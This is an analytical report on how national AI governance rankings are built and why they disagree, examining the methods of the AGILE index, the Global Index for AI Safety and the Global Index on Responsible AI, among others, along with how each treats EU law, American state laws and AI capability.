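# How national leadership in AI governance is assessed, and how it relates to leadership in AI capability

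## What does it mean to lead in AI governance, and in AI capability?

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, standards and practices that a society uses to direct and limit the development and use of artificial intelligence. Several research groups rank countries by it, and they disagree about who leads. The disagreement is clearest over the United States, which came first of 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a ranking from Yi Zeng's research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It again came first of 40 in an index released in July 2026 by a centre linked to Fudan University in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). But the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which rates countries by how far their AI policies fit democratic values, moved the US down to the third of its five tiers in 2026, according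 to *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* by its founder, Rotenberg (2026). *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) also scored at least sixteen European countries higher than the US.

The rankings probably differ because these groups set out to measure different things and gave them similar names. The Fudan ranking came out about three months after CAIDP's, so a change in American policy between the two can't account for much of the gap. National pride doesn't explain it either, since both of the rankings that put the US first come from Chinese institutions.

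### Four meanings of governance leadership

A country leads in AI governance if it is ahead of other countries by some stated measure. People who talk about governance leadership have at least four measures in mind: the strictest binding rules, the most competent institutions, the most influence on other countries' rules, and the safest outcomes. A country can lead on one of these without leading on the others.

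Peru has binding rules on AI, meaning rules backed by legal penalties. A decree of September 2025 prohibits manipulative or deceptive uses of AI and specifically protects children and other vulnerable groups. Adams and colleagues single it out as an exception in a region where most AI policy is voluntary. But Peru does not appear in the *Global Index for AI Safety*'s list of national AI safety institutions, compiled earlier that year. Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, writes in a foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* that countries such as Peru have the legal skill but lack bargaining power with the companies whose products they regulate, because they depend on foreign technology that they cannot yet replace.

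The United Kingdom is close to the reverse. It has no general AI statute, but in November 2023 it set up one of the first AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks), and a year later it added a separate laboratory for AI security research. An index that records founding dates shows that the institute exists but doesn't measure its competence, which is harder to assess.

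A country can also influence AI governance abroad before it passes its own AI law. Japan led the Hiroshima AI Process, a 2023 G7 project that produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but didn't pass a national AI law until 2025. By then other governments had joined the process's group of "Friends", which includes sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

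Most people presumably want governance to produce safe outcomes, but these are the hardest of the four to rank. Adams and colleagues gave Liberia zero for AI policy. They also looked for credible evidence that governments use AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights, such as mass biometric surveillance or social scoring. They found it in 35 of 135 countries, including France, Germany, the UK and the US, but not Liberia. Liberia therefore does better than those four countries on this measure despite its zero for policy, probably because its government uses little AI or because nobody has documented what it does use. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that countries that disclose more, or have a more active civil society, are more likely to be listed. Data on other outcomes is worse. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter in the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered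 AI, concludes that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist.

### Safety as a part of governance, and capability as something else

AI safety is the part of AI governance that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Governance also covers workers' rights, discrimination, the environmental impact of data centres, and how governments buy and disclose their own AI systems. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the index's methodology paper, describes governing AI as ensuring that it benefits society while "preventing and mitigating the harms it might cause".

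"Safety and Security" is one of 17 policy indicators in the index of Adams and colleagues, alongside gender equality, labour protections and public procurement, while Zeng's index covers only safety. Because of this difference in scope, the US can lead one ranking and trail in the other without either index being wrong. Countries do treat safety differently from other issues. Of those that Adams and colleagues assessed, 51% have a framework on AI safety and security, while 29% have one on labour protections.

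Capability leadership means being ahead in building powerful AI systems, or in the compute, talent and money needed to build them. The systems that matter most are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The definition includes inputs because a country can be strong in them while building few frontier models. Taiwan is an example. The same mapping of twenty jurisdictions notes that Taiwan's semiconductor industry has the largest market capitalisation of any it covers. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* reports the 2024 edition of a tool that combines 42 indicators, such as notable models, private investment and patents. The tool ranked the US first, China a distant second and the UK third.

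Many well-known "AI rankings" measure something else, usually called readiness or preparedness. In Adeleke and colleagues' classification, the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a consultancy, measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services, and the International Monetary Fund's index measures how ready economies are to adopt it. CAIDP's index and the OECD's concern governance and values. A government can be very ready to use AI but have few rules about how it does so.

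Index makers often mix governance and capability. The Fudan governance index includes capability as one of its four dimensions, alongside responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Stanford's tool, which measures AI strength, includes research on responsible AI. Finding out whether capable countries also govern well requires measuring the two separately, because a governance index that includes capability will show some relationship between them even if capable countries govern no better than others.

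### The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In 2025, federal and state AI policy in the United States moved in opposite directions. A January executive order rescinded earlier federal directives on AI and made American dominance the aim, while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). California, for instance, now requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols. In December 2025, another executive order sought to limit such state laws. A country's rank can therefore depend on whether researchers look below the national level. In *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, Whitford (2026) suggests that state lawmaking may be keeping the US from falling below the middle of the CAIDP ranking.

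The European Union can make law that binds all 27 of its member states, and it did so for AI with the AI Act of 2024. The Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models followed in August. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an AI Office to oversee those developers.

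The United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020, four years before the EU adopted the AI Act. The Act therefore does not apply in Britain, but British firms must comply with it when they sell into the EU. The UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the UK and the US declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries endorsed. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is based in London but has an American parent company. The *Global Index for AI Safety* counts DeepMind as British.

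### What the EU's status does to a country ranking

Most rankings do not list the EU because it is not a country, so each ranking team has had to decide how to treat EU law.

Adams and colleagues counted the AI Act, together with the EU's data protection regulation and its Digital Services Act, as binding frameworks on 10 of their 17 policy indicators for each of the 21 member states they assessed. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, they recorded 76 gains in enforceable coverage worldwide, and they attribute 51 to the AI Act. They say that EU law explains much of the member states' strong results and may hide how little enforceable law other countries have added.

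Crediting each member state with EU law is fair as a measure of the rules in force, because someone living in Portugal does have those protections. It is more doubtful as a measure of leadership, because one act of lawmaking in Brussels counts as progress in 21 countries, including some that may have contributed little to it. It also reduces the differences between members, whose scores on frameworks can then differ only on the seven remaining indicators. The credit covers only the text of the law, because the team assessed implementation only at the national level. This appears to leave the AI Office, the body with direct responsibility for the largest model developers, outside every country's score.

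Other rankings handle the problem differently. Zeng's index includes the AI Office in its timeline of new institutions, but its country-by-country list of safety institutions has no entry for the EU or for Germany, which had no national institute at the time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* treats the EU as a twentieth jurisdiction alongside France and Germany. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks preparedness for the possibility that AI systems become sentient, also lists the EU separately, placing it second and Germany and France further down.

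Ready-made comparisons of the EU with the US are rare. A reader can average the member states, pick the strongest one, or look at the EU's own laws and offices, and these methods can give three different answers. The last is the most sensible for questions about who regulates frontier developers, because the relevant powers are held at EU level.

### Kinds of measure, and who uses them

The rankings above are mostly composite indices, which turn many indicators into a single score by putting them on a common scale, weighting them and averaging. Adams and colleagues reduced 68,138 data points, which researchers in 135 countries gathered by questionnaire, to one score between 0 and 100 for each country.

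A second approach is to code legal texts, recording which duties laws and policies contain and whether those duties are binding. The twenty-jurisdiction mapping is an example. A cruder version counts documents. Stanford HAI tracks which countries have published a national AI strategy, but warns that such data shows "policy intent rather than actual progress".

Other assessments count research and institutions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks whether a country has a national safety institute, dedicated research funding and published safety research. Even counts involve judgment, because the choice of denominator can change which country leads. China and the US each produced over 28% of the AI safety papers from the 40 countries Zeng covers, but Singapore led when safety papers were measured as a share of each country's own AI research, at 9.1%.

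Opinion surveys are a weaker guide to governance. Stanford HAI reports that both optimism and nervousness about AI rose worldwide in 2025. Good rules might make people less nervous, but so might good products or familiarity, and surveys don't usually separate these causes.

Records of incidents and enforcement come closest to measuring outcomes. The *Global Index for AI Safety* counts nearly 22 times as many incidents in 2024 as in 2022, using the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on news reports. Harm probably did not grow that much, as AI use and press interest also grew. An index that marks countries down for reported incidents, as this one does, will tend to penalise those with many users and a busy press. Enforcement records (investigations, orders, fines) would avoid some of this bias, but they are still short for AI-specific law because even the AI Act's first prohibitions are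 less than two years old.

The makers of these indices mostly hope that governments will use them to find gaps. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) names policymakers, researchers and civil society organisations as its users, and Adams and colleagues add funders who want to know where support is most needed. Legislatures have an interest too. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits and advises for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging American competitiveness in AI. One of its four pillars is governance, which includes a way to rank nations by their ability to influence global AI standards. This ranking applies the third meaning of leadership above to competition over the economy and national security.

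The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* argues that an index is valuable for the gaps it reveals, such as a strong strategy with weak enforcement, and not for its ranking. Zeng's team also says it does not want to sort countries into paragons and laggards, but soon afterwards presents a bar chart that orders all 40 by score. Others tend to repeat the ranking. China Daily, for example, put China's second place in its headline and printed none of the scores.

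## How is a country ranking of AI governance built?

The AI Governance International Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, ranks 40 countries. Its July 2025 edition put China first and the United States second, reversing their order in the first edition of February 2024. Yi Zeng's group in Beijing produces the index, and also produced the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which ranked the US first that same year. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring rules in enough detail to trace how a single law affects a country's total score, so readers can check its explanation of why the US lost its lead.

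The index groups 43 indicators into 17 dimensions, and the dimensions into four pillars. An indicator is a single measured item, such as whether a country has a general AI law. The first pillar is AI development. The second is the governance environment, which includes the number of AI incidents. The third is governance instruments, such as strategies, laws and standards. The fourth is governance effectiveness, which the team judges by public attitudes, digital inclusion, open models and research output.

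*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is based on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", because too little governance lets AI harm society and too much stifles innovation. However, the total score is a plain average of the four pillars and doesn't depend on how closely governance and development match. Development is one of the pillars, so a country gains by building more AI whether or not its governance keeps up. The team also sorts countries into types that reflect the match, but these types don't affect the ranking.

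### Gathering the data

To assess governance instruments, researchers read public documents and answer mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the government has published an AI strategy or has set up or designated a body to govern AI. The cut-off is March 2025. Much of the remaining data comes from other organisations. The environment pillar uses the World Bank's governance indicators and the UN's Human Development Index, among others, and takes data on AI incidents from four databases. Data on public attitudes comes mainly from a 2024 Ipsos survey of 23,685 adults in 32 countries.

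The team also counts research papers. It assigns each author to a country by the institution named on the paper, or by the author's collaborators if the paper gives no address. In the 2025 edition, a paper counts as governance research if its title contains a keyword such as "transparency" or "privacy". The count therefore presumably includes some technical papers, such as those on training models without exposing personal data, as well as papers on policy.

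For the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues instead searched titles and abstracts for words like "governance", "policy" and "ethics", then used a language model to help weed out irrelevant papers. They found that 3% to 4% of AI papers concerned governance. The 2025 edition puts the share at 10.4% in 2020, rising to 14.4% in 2025. Most of the difference between the editions must come from the method, because even the new figure for 2020 is about three times the 2024 edition's figure.

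### Scoring a law

On the indicator for comprehensive AI law, a country scores 100 if it has a general AI law in effect, 50 if it has only a published draft or a law that has not yet taken effect, and 0 otherwise. Indonesia, which had plans but no published draft, scores 0. Laws on a single area, such as self-driving cars or generative AI, count under a separate indicator, as do data protection laws that cover AI.

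Any legally binding document can qualify, including an executive order, but it must apply nationally. American state laws therefore add nothing to the US score, however many people they cover. A law's strictness doesn't affect the score. A law that mainly promotes AI could earn full marks, because the rule covers laws made to "govern or develop" AI.

EU members score 100 for the AI Act because the team treats a regional law that a country complies with and implements as equivalent to a national one. The team credits the Act to 14 EU members and to Norway, which is not in the EU. The 2024 edition excluded regional laws, so the change helped European countries.

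South Korea's score shows how rough the scale is. The country got 50 because it passed a general AI law in December 2024 that would not take effect until January 2026. The EU's AI Act was formally in force by the March 2025 cut-off, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models were still months away. EU members' 50-point lead over South Korea on this indicator therefore reflects when the laws took effect more than how much protection people had at the time.

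### Putting different units on one scale

Yes-or-no answers are already on a scale from 0 to 100. Patents, investment and supercomputers are not, so the team has to convert them to it, a step called normalisation. The basic formula is:

score = 25 × (country's figure − mean) / standard deviation + 50

The standard deviation measures how widely the countries are spread around the mean. A country at the mean gets 50, and one a standard deviation above it gets 75. The team limits scores to the range from 0 to 100.

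Both editions call the divisor the "statistical variance", but this must be a slip for the standard deviation, which is the variance's square root. The 2024 edition's worked example counts important machine-learning systems in 14 countries, with a mean of 32.1 and a standard deviation of 67.0. China had 44 systems, and 25 × (44 − 32.1) / 67.0 + 50 gives 54, the score in the example. The US had 255, which gives 133, capped at 100. If the divisor were the variance (about 4,489), China would get 50 and the US 51, and the indicator would hardly distinguish between countries.

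A score built this way depends on which other countries are in the index. If the team had added 26 countries with no important systems to the example, taking the total from 14 to 40, the mean would fall to about 11 and the standard deviation to about 42. China's score would rise from 54 to 70 even though it had built nothing new, while the US would stay at 100 because of the cap. The countries that joined in 2025 have some AI, so the real effect will differ, but expanding the index can change the gap between two countries that were already in it.

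The simple formula also bunches countries at the bottom. In the example, India (three systems), Russia (one) and Brazil (none) score 39, 38 and 38. To spread them out, the team uses what it calls percentile-fit normalisation, which means standardising the scores, setting a group of them aside, and repeating the process on the rest until there are four groups. India then scores 19, Russia 11 and Brazil 0. India now leads Russia by eight points with two more systems, while Britain, higher up the table, leads Canada by six points with six more systems.

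That choice is defensible when one country has 255 systems and several have none, but the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes several alternatives. Min-max scaling, for example, scores each country by how far its figure lies between the lowest and the highest. It would give China 17 for its 44 systems, compared with 54 from the simple formula and 65 from the percentile-fit method.

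### Filling in missing data

The Ipsos survey covers 32 countries, so at least eight of the 40 have no data from it. Zeng and colleagues fill in a missing figure by multiplying the country's figure from the year before, if there is one, by the average growth across all countries. Otherwise they replace a missing item with the country's score for its indicator, a missing indicator with the score for its dimension, and a missing dimension with the score for its pillar.

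Estimating a missing score from related ones works well if the scores tend to rise and fall together, but some scores in the effectiveness pillar don't. The team finds that in richer countries, public trust and optimism about AI tend to be lower, while internet use among older and poorer people tends to be higher. If a rich country has no data on attitudes, filling the gap from the rest of the pillar will probably make its public look more trusting than it is.

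The OECD handbook warns that filling each gap with a single value understates the uncertainty. It recommends either reporting how reliable each filled value is or filling each gap several times to see how much the results vary. AGILE fills each gap with a single value and does not report how reliable it is. The 2024 edition used a different rule, filling each gap with the average score of countries with a similar estimated rank, so some scores may have changed between editions only because the rule changed.

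### Averaging and weights

In the last stage, the team averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and pillars into the total score. Before averaging, it subtracts the AI incidents score from 100 so that more incidents count against a country.

An item's weight is the share of the total score that depends on it. Equal averaging at every level produces very unequal weights, because an indicator that is alone in its dimension counts for far more than one that shares its dimension with several others. For example, the pillar for governance instruments is a quarter of the total and has seven dimensions, and its legislation dimension has three indicators. A comprehensive AI law therefore has a weight of 1/4 × 1/7 × 1/3, or 1/84.

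| Indicator | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Reported AI incidents | 1/8 | 12.5% |
| Private investment in AI | 1/24 | 4.2% |
| National AI governance body | 1/28 | 3.6% |
| Large-scale AI systems developed | 1/48 | 2.1% |
| Comprehensive AI law | 1/84 | 1.2% |
| Internet use by people on low incomes | 1/100 | 1.0% |

Reported incidents count for more than ten times as much as a comprehensive AI law, and more than three times as much as all three indicators on legislation together. These weights follow from how many items the team put under each heading, and it seems unlikely that anyone chose them deliberately.

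An indicator can also have less influence on the ranking than its weight suggests. All 40 countries have published an AI strategy, so the indicator that records this adds the same amount to every total and does not change any country's rank.

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. It also notes that in a plain average, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A country that scores 90 for AI development, 10 for governance instruments and 50 on the other two pillars averages 50, the same as a country that scores 50 on all four. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the first country about 39 and the second 50. The geometric mean therefore seems to fit AGILE's principle that governance should match development better than the plain average does.

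### Did the repeal of an executive order put China ahead?

Zeng and colleagues say that the US fell to second place primarily because of a "more lenient policy trend on AI legislation". Their one example is the Trump administration's repeal, in January 2025, of President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. They add that the US was drafting new comprehensive legislation, which lowered its score on an indicator. Under their rules, its score for comprehensive AI law would have fallen from 100 to 50.

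A 50-point fall with a weight of 1/84 lowers the total by about 0.6 points. In the 2024 edition, the US scored 72.3 and China 68.5, a gap of 3.8 points. The repeal would therefore close less than a sixth of that gap.

The team rescales some dimensions before averaging them into pillars, which could make the effect larger or smaller. But it appears to leave dimensions about governance instruments as plain averages. The top score in that pillar is 99.9, which supports this reading. Most countries did well on strategy, so recentring the scores around 50 would have pulled even a perfect strategy score well below 100. Even if rescaling had doubled the effect, it would be only 1.2 points.

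The "lenient trend" may mean more than the repeal, but the whole legislation dimension has a weight of only 1/28. Even if the US had gone from full marks to zero on all three of the dimension's indicators, it would have lost about 3.6 points, slightly less than the gap. According to the same report, China was also still drafting a comprehensive law, so it presumably scored 50 on that indicator too. If so, the repeal only lowered the US score on that indicator to China's.

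The appendix on scoring, however, names the US as an example of a country scoring 100, because it "has both implemented AI comprehensive laws and has AI laws in development". If the appendix is right, the repeal did not lower the US score on this indicator. The example may be left over from before the repeal, or the team may have had another federal measure in mind. Both statements appear in the pre-release version, which carries a warning that the final release may contain updates.

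Changes in method more likely explain much of the swap. Between the editions, the index grew from 14 countries to 40 and from 39 indicators to 43, and the team changed its rules on laws and missing data. Some of the new indicators probably helped China, including public trust in AI and expectations of its effects, both from the Ipsos survey. The Chinese public is among the more trusting of AI, and the American public is among the more cautious. Other additions, such as telecommunications development, may have helped the US.

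Real changes in the two countries may also have contributed to the US-China swap. Scoring the 2024 data again under the 2025 rules would separate these from changes in method. The team has not published such a comparison, so the swap is weak evidence about American policy.

### Testing whether a ranking is robust

The OECD handbook lists ten steps for building a composite index, and the seventh is to test how much the results depend on the builder's choices. In this step, uncertainty analysis measures how much the scores and ranks change when those choices vary, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices caused most of the change.

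The builder should vary nearly all the choices described above, including which indicators to use, how to fill gaps, how to normalise, what weights to use and how to combine the scores. The builder should also allow for errors in the data. This means recalculating the ranking many times, often thousands, with a different combination each time. The builder can then publish a range of ranks for each country along with its main rank. A country that comes first in the published ranking has a solid lead if it also comes first in nearly every run, but not if it ranges from first to fifth.

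AGILE needs such a test because its leading countries have similar scores. In the 2024 edition, Singapore had 66.4 points, Canada 64.9, Germany 62.6 and the UK 61.4. A single yes-or-no judgment with a weight of 1/28, such as whether a country has an AI governance body, is worth 3.6 points. The gaps between consecutive countries from second place (China) to sixth (the UK) are all smaller than that, so one researcher's reading of one document could change their order.

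The handbook also recommends comparing an index with related measures, but it warns against correlating an index with something it already includes and advises taking such measures out first. Zeng and colleagues report that countries with higher GDP per person tend to score higher on AGILE, and suggest that economic development supports stronger governance. But the Human Development Index, one of AGILE's sources, includes income per person, so some of the correlation is built in.

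Neither edition of AGILE includes an uncertainty or sensitivity analysis of its ranking. The closest thing is the 2024 comparison of normalisation methods, which covers one indicator and doesn't show how the choice of method affects countries' overall ranks. It is unclear whether any other AI governance index includes such tests.

The handbook dates from 2008, and the Joint Research Centre offers software, the COIN Tool, that implements many of its recommendations, so lack of guidance is not the obstacle. Outsiders could also run some of the tests. Zeng and colleagues compared six related indices in 2024 and found that all six had published their methods and all but UNESCO's had published scores and data.

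## Which countries do the rankings put first, and why do they disagree?

Of six rankings that came out between 2024 and July 2026, four put the United States first. In a fifth, Norway leads and the US is 27th. The sixth, from CAIDP, sorts countries into tiers and puts the US two tiers below the UK.

The Government AI Readiness Index covers the most countries. For its 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) at Oxford Insights scored 195 governments on how well they can use AI to benefit the public. Oxford Insights still listed that edition as current in October 2026. Earlier editions covered only AI in public services. The Fudan ranking, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), weights its four dimensions equally. A panel of experts weighted the Stanford tool's eight categories, according to Kelly's *United States Leads in Stanford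 HAI Global AI Ranking*.

| Index and publisher | Date | Countries | What it counts | Share for capability | US | UK | France | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng's group, Beijing) | Feb 2025 | 40 | Safety institutes, laws, research, incidents, international participation | No pillar for AI in general; one of six for safety research | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
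| Global AI Governance Index (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Shanghai) | Jul 2026 | 40 | Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness, sustainability | One quarter | 1 | 3–8 | 3–8 | 3–8 | 2 |
| AI and Democratic Values Index (CAIDP; Rotenberg) | Apr 2026 | 90 | 12 metrics on rights, participation and international commitments | None | Tier III | Tier I | Tier II | Tier II | Tier IV |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (Adams and colleagues, South Africa) | 2026 | 135 | Policy, civil society, wider political and social conditions | None | 27 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 42 |
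| Government AI Readiness Index (Iida and colleagues, UK) | Jan 2026 (corrected) | 195 | Policy, governance, infrastructure, adoption, AI sector, resilience | Two of six pillars | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Stanford HAI; Kelly) | 2024 | Top ten given | Research, economy, education, infrastructure, policy and other categories | At least four of eight categories | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

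Britain, France and Germany are in the top nine of every numbered ranking and in CAIDP's top two tiers. The ranks of the US and China vary far more. Britain's rank probably varies little because the country set up a safety institute early, has strong data protection and has signed most of the relevant declarations, all of which very different compilers reward.

Differences in which countries the indexes cover explain little of the movement in rank, although a country can fall further in a list of 135 than in a list of 40. Among the 35 countries that appear in both the index of Adams and colleagues and the safety index, the scores of Adams and colleagues put the US 19th and China 26th, while the safety index puts them first and third. Coverage probably matters more near the top of the European table. Adams and colleagues included countries where they could recruit suitable researchers, and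 their index lacks Denmark, Finland and Sweden.

### Whether capability counts as governance

The readiness index shows most clearly how capability affects a ranking, because Iida and colleagues publish separate scores for all six pillars. The US ranks first overall but 27th on the governance pillar, with a score of 82.5. That pillar covers a government's AI principles, its own practices and its arrangements for compliance. Ireland leads it with 94.6, while the UK is seventh, Germany ninth and China tenth.

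The US makes up much of the difference through the two pillars closest to capability, AI infrastructure and the development and spread of AI. It leads China, the runner-up on both, by more than 13 points on each. These two pillars also seem to carry more weight than the other four. Denmark's simple average across all six is higher than Germany's, Singapore's and China's, but it ranks 11th, well behind all three, and its weakest scores are on infrastructure and development.

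It is reasonable for the index to count access to computing power, because Iida and colleagues ask whether a government can get public benefit from AI, and a government without that access will struggle to. But we can learn little about American rules from the US's first place in AI readiness.

Kyrgyzstan is a more extreme case. It ranks 119th in the readiness index, 61 places behind Kazakhstan, according to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan ranks 119th in AI Readiness Index, lagging behind neighbors*. Adams and colleagues rank it 31st, 39 places ahead of Kazakhstan. They credit its 2025 digital code, which lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Kyrgyzstan was able to adopt this law even though it has little computing power and few AI companies.

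The Fudan index makes capability a quarter of the total. According to China Daily, the index describes a "governance ladder" on which a country climbs from capability to responsibility, then inclusiveness and finally sustainability. Starting with capability makes some sense, because officials who have never worked with advanced models will find it hard to oversee them. But most of a country's capability belongs to private companies, and a government doesn't become a better regulator because a company in its territory trains a larger model.

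Capability can't fully explain the American lead in that index. The US total is 77.5, so even if its capability score were a perfect 100, it would average 70 on the other three dimensions. The third-placed country's total is at most 58, so the US would probably stay in the top two without its capability score, though not necessarily ahead of China.

The safety index has no pillar for general AI capability, but capability has some effect on the scores through company grades. One of the six pillars concerns existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. For 40% of that pillar, Zeng's team used grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, gave to six AI companies in 2024. Four of the companies are American, one is Chinese, and one, Google DeepMind, is British on the team's count. The other 37 countries had no company to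 grade. If the six pillars count equally, the company grades are worth up to 6.7 points, while the American lead over Britain is 1.4 points. The best American grade was a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D.

CAIDP leaves capability out on purpose. In the Tech Policy Press article *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on Domination*, its researchers explain that they study public participation, independent oversight, accountability and fundamental rights, and don't aim to rank technology.

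### Rights or catastrophic risk

Norway ranks first in the index by Adams and colleagues but 28th of 40 in the safety index by Zeng's team, because the two indexes measure different things. Zeng's team lists no safety institute, safety law or technical framework for Norway, and credits it with only one of the ten international activities in the index. In the index by Adams and colleagues, safety and security is one of four policy indicators in one of five dimensions, and makes up only 3% of the total.

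CAIDP's 12 metrics include whether a country has implemented the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whether it has an independent AI agency, and whether the public can take part in making AI policy. Rotenberg says a country can't reach the top tier if it shuts civil society out. None of the metrics specifically covers testing dangerous models.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* is weak evidence that the US leads on catastrophic risk. Its existential risk pillar reserves 60% of the marks for government strategy, and the team found no such strategy in any of the 40 countries. The law it lists for the US is Senate bill 754, a cybersecurity bill from 2015. It lists China's Cybersecurity Law and Britain's Online Safety Act in the same column, and acknowledges that most of these laws are about cybersecurity and information security. The American first place therefore reflects cybersecurity,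 institutes, papers and participation in international meetings much more than any plan for a catastrophe.

The team also uses "safety" in an oddly broad sense. Its list of national AI safety institutions includes Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, for which it cites a government notice about new tools against cybercrime. A rights organisation might well mark a country down for police use of AI.

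Adams and colleagues' scores for the US and China show how a focus on rights can affect a ranking. The two countries score almost the same on AI policy, which makes up 60% of the total (51.1 for the US and 50.9 for China), but the US finishes almost ten points ahead overall. Most of the gap comes from the "enabling conditions" pillar, where the US scores 73.0 and China 48.5. This pillar makes up 30% of the total and uses outside data on factors such as the rule of law, egalitarian democracy, access to public information and low-carbon energy. On policy alone, the US would rank 23rd and China 26th.

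Including such conditions is reasonable if the question is whether people are protected, since a right to challenge an algorithm offers little protection where courts do not act independently. But it also means that the ranking partly repeats existing rankings of democracy and development. The policy pillar is more useful for readers who want to know only what governments have done about AI.

Countries also lose part of their score if their governments use AI in ways that threaten rights. One documented category of misuse takes 4% off a country's score, two take off 7%, three take off 9%, and four or more take off 10%. The published scores imply that the US, the UK, France and Germany each lost 7% and China 10%. Without the penalty, the US would move up only one place, but the Netherlands would come first. It scores 77.2 before the penalty, compared with Norway's 75.3, but loses 10% and drops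 to fifth. The Dutch penalty may be partly due to good disclosure, which makes misuse easier to find.

The indices also differ in how they treat non-binding policy. Adams and colleagues score a binding framework higher than a voluntary one. Iida and colleagues accept that governments can pursue similar goals through law or non-binding programmes, and include measures of both. A country with many guidelines and few statutes will tend to do better in Iida and colleagues' index.

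### Whether state laws count

Most of the rankings don't cover American state laws. Adams and colleagues accept only frameworks from national or federal governments, although they credit EU members with EU law. The AI Act therefore raises France's score, but a California statute doesn't raise the US score.

There is a fair argument for treating the two laws differently, since the AI Act covers everyone in France while a California law leaves out most Americans. But large AI developers cluster in California, and a state law may matter about as much for them as a federal one. Partial credit, based on the share of the population or industry covered, would be more accurate than all or nothing, but it would take much more work across 135 countries.

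The omission of state laws could account for a large part of the low US rank. If counting them raised the US policy score from 51.1 to the French level of 72.8, which is a generous assumption, and everything else stayed the same, the US total would rise from 53.3 to about 65.5. That would move the US from 27th to ninth, still behind France, Germany and the UK.

It is less clear whether state laws help the US in CAIDP's index, as Whitford suggests they do. Rotenberg says the metrics are based on what national governments do, so state laws shouldn't help if the assessors follow that description strictly. They may still have counted for a metric like algorithmic transparency, where an assessor has to judge the general situation in a country. It would be unwise to rely on Whitford's suggestion without seeing how the assessors scored each metric.

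### Whether signing declarations earns points

In February 2025, the US was the only country with a tick for all ten activities that make up the data for the international participation pillar of the *Global Index for AI Safety*. Five of the activities involve governments, and include the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and two documents on military AI. The other five involve companies, academics and civil society. They include a 2023 statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and three meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

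China has ticks for two of the five government activities and all five of the others, so its government had taken part much less than its researchers and companies. A single count of ticks would hide this difference, though the team lists government activities as a separate dimension.

The UK has nine ticks. It lacks one for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit, presumably because Google signed as an American company. Yet the index treats Google DeepMind as British in its company grades. The US and the UK are only 1.4 points apart, so small choices like this could decide which comes first.

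CAIDP also gives countries credit for endorsing the OECD's AI principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, guidance on AI and privacy, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. These endorsements account for four of its 12 metrics, and others measure implementation. The treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, is the first binding international agreement on AI, and 45 countries had signed or ratified it by 2026.

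The US signed the treaty under Biden and the OECD principles during Trump's first term. Rotenberg still counts the US as a treaty signatory, though he reports that the Trump administration has stopped engaging with the treaty. So the US presumably keeps its points for endorsement, and its downgrade must have come mainly from the metrics that depend on judgment about current practice. This fits the reasons he gives, which include the repeal of Biden's executive order, the end of safety research programmes at federal agencies, and withdrawal from 66 international organisations.

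A signature is better evidence of a government's intentions when it signed than of what it will do two years later, after an election, because the signature remains even if the policy changes. However, signatures are easy to verify, and assessors in different countries will record them the same way, which is not true of most indicators.

### How old the data are

The safety index came out on 7 February 2025, within weeks of Trump's return to office, so it records an American position that the Biden administration had largely built. The repeal of Biden's executive order wouldn't have changed its entry for American law, which is the cybersecurity bill of 2015. But the American and British marks for participation would have to be reconsidered in a new edition, because both countries refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, just after the index came out.

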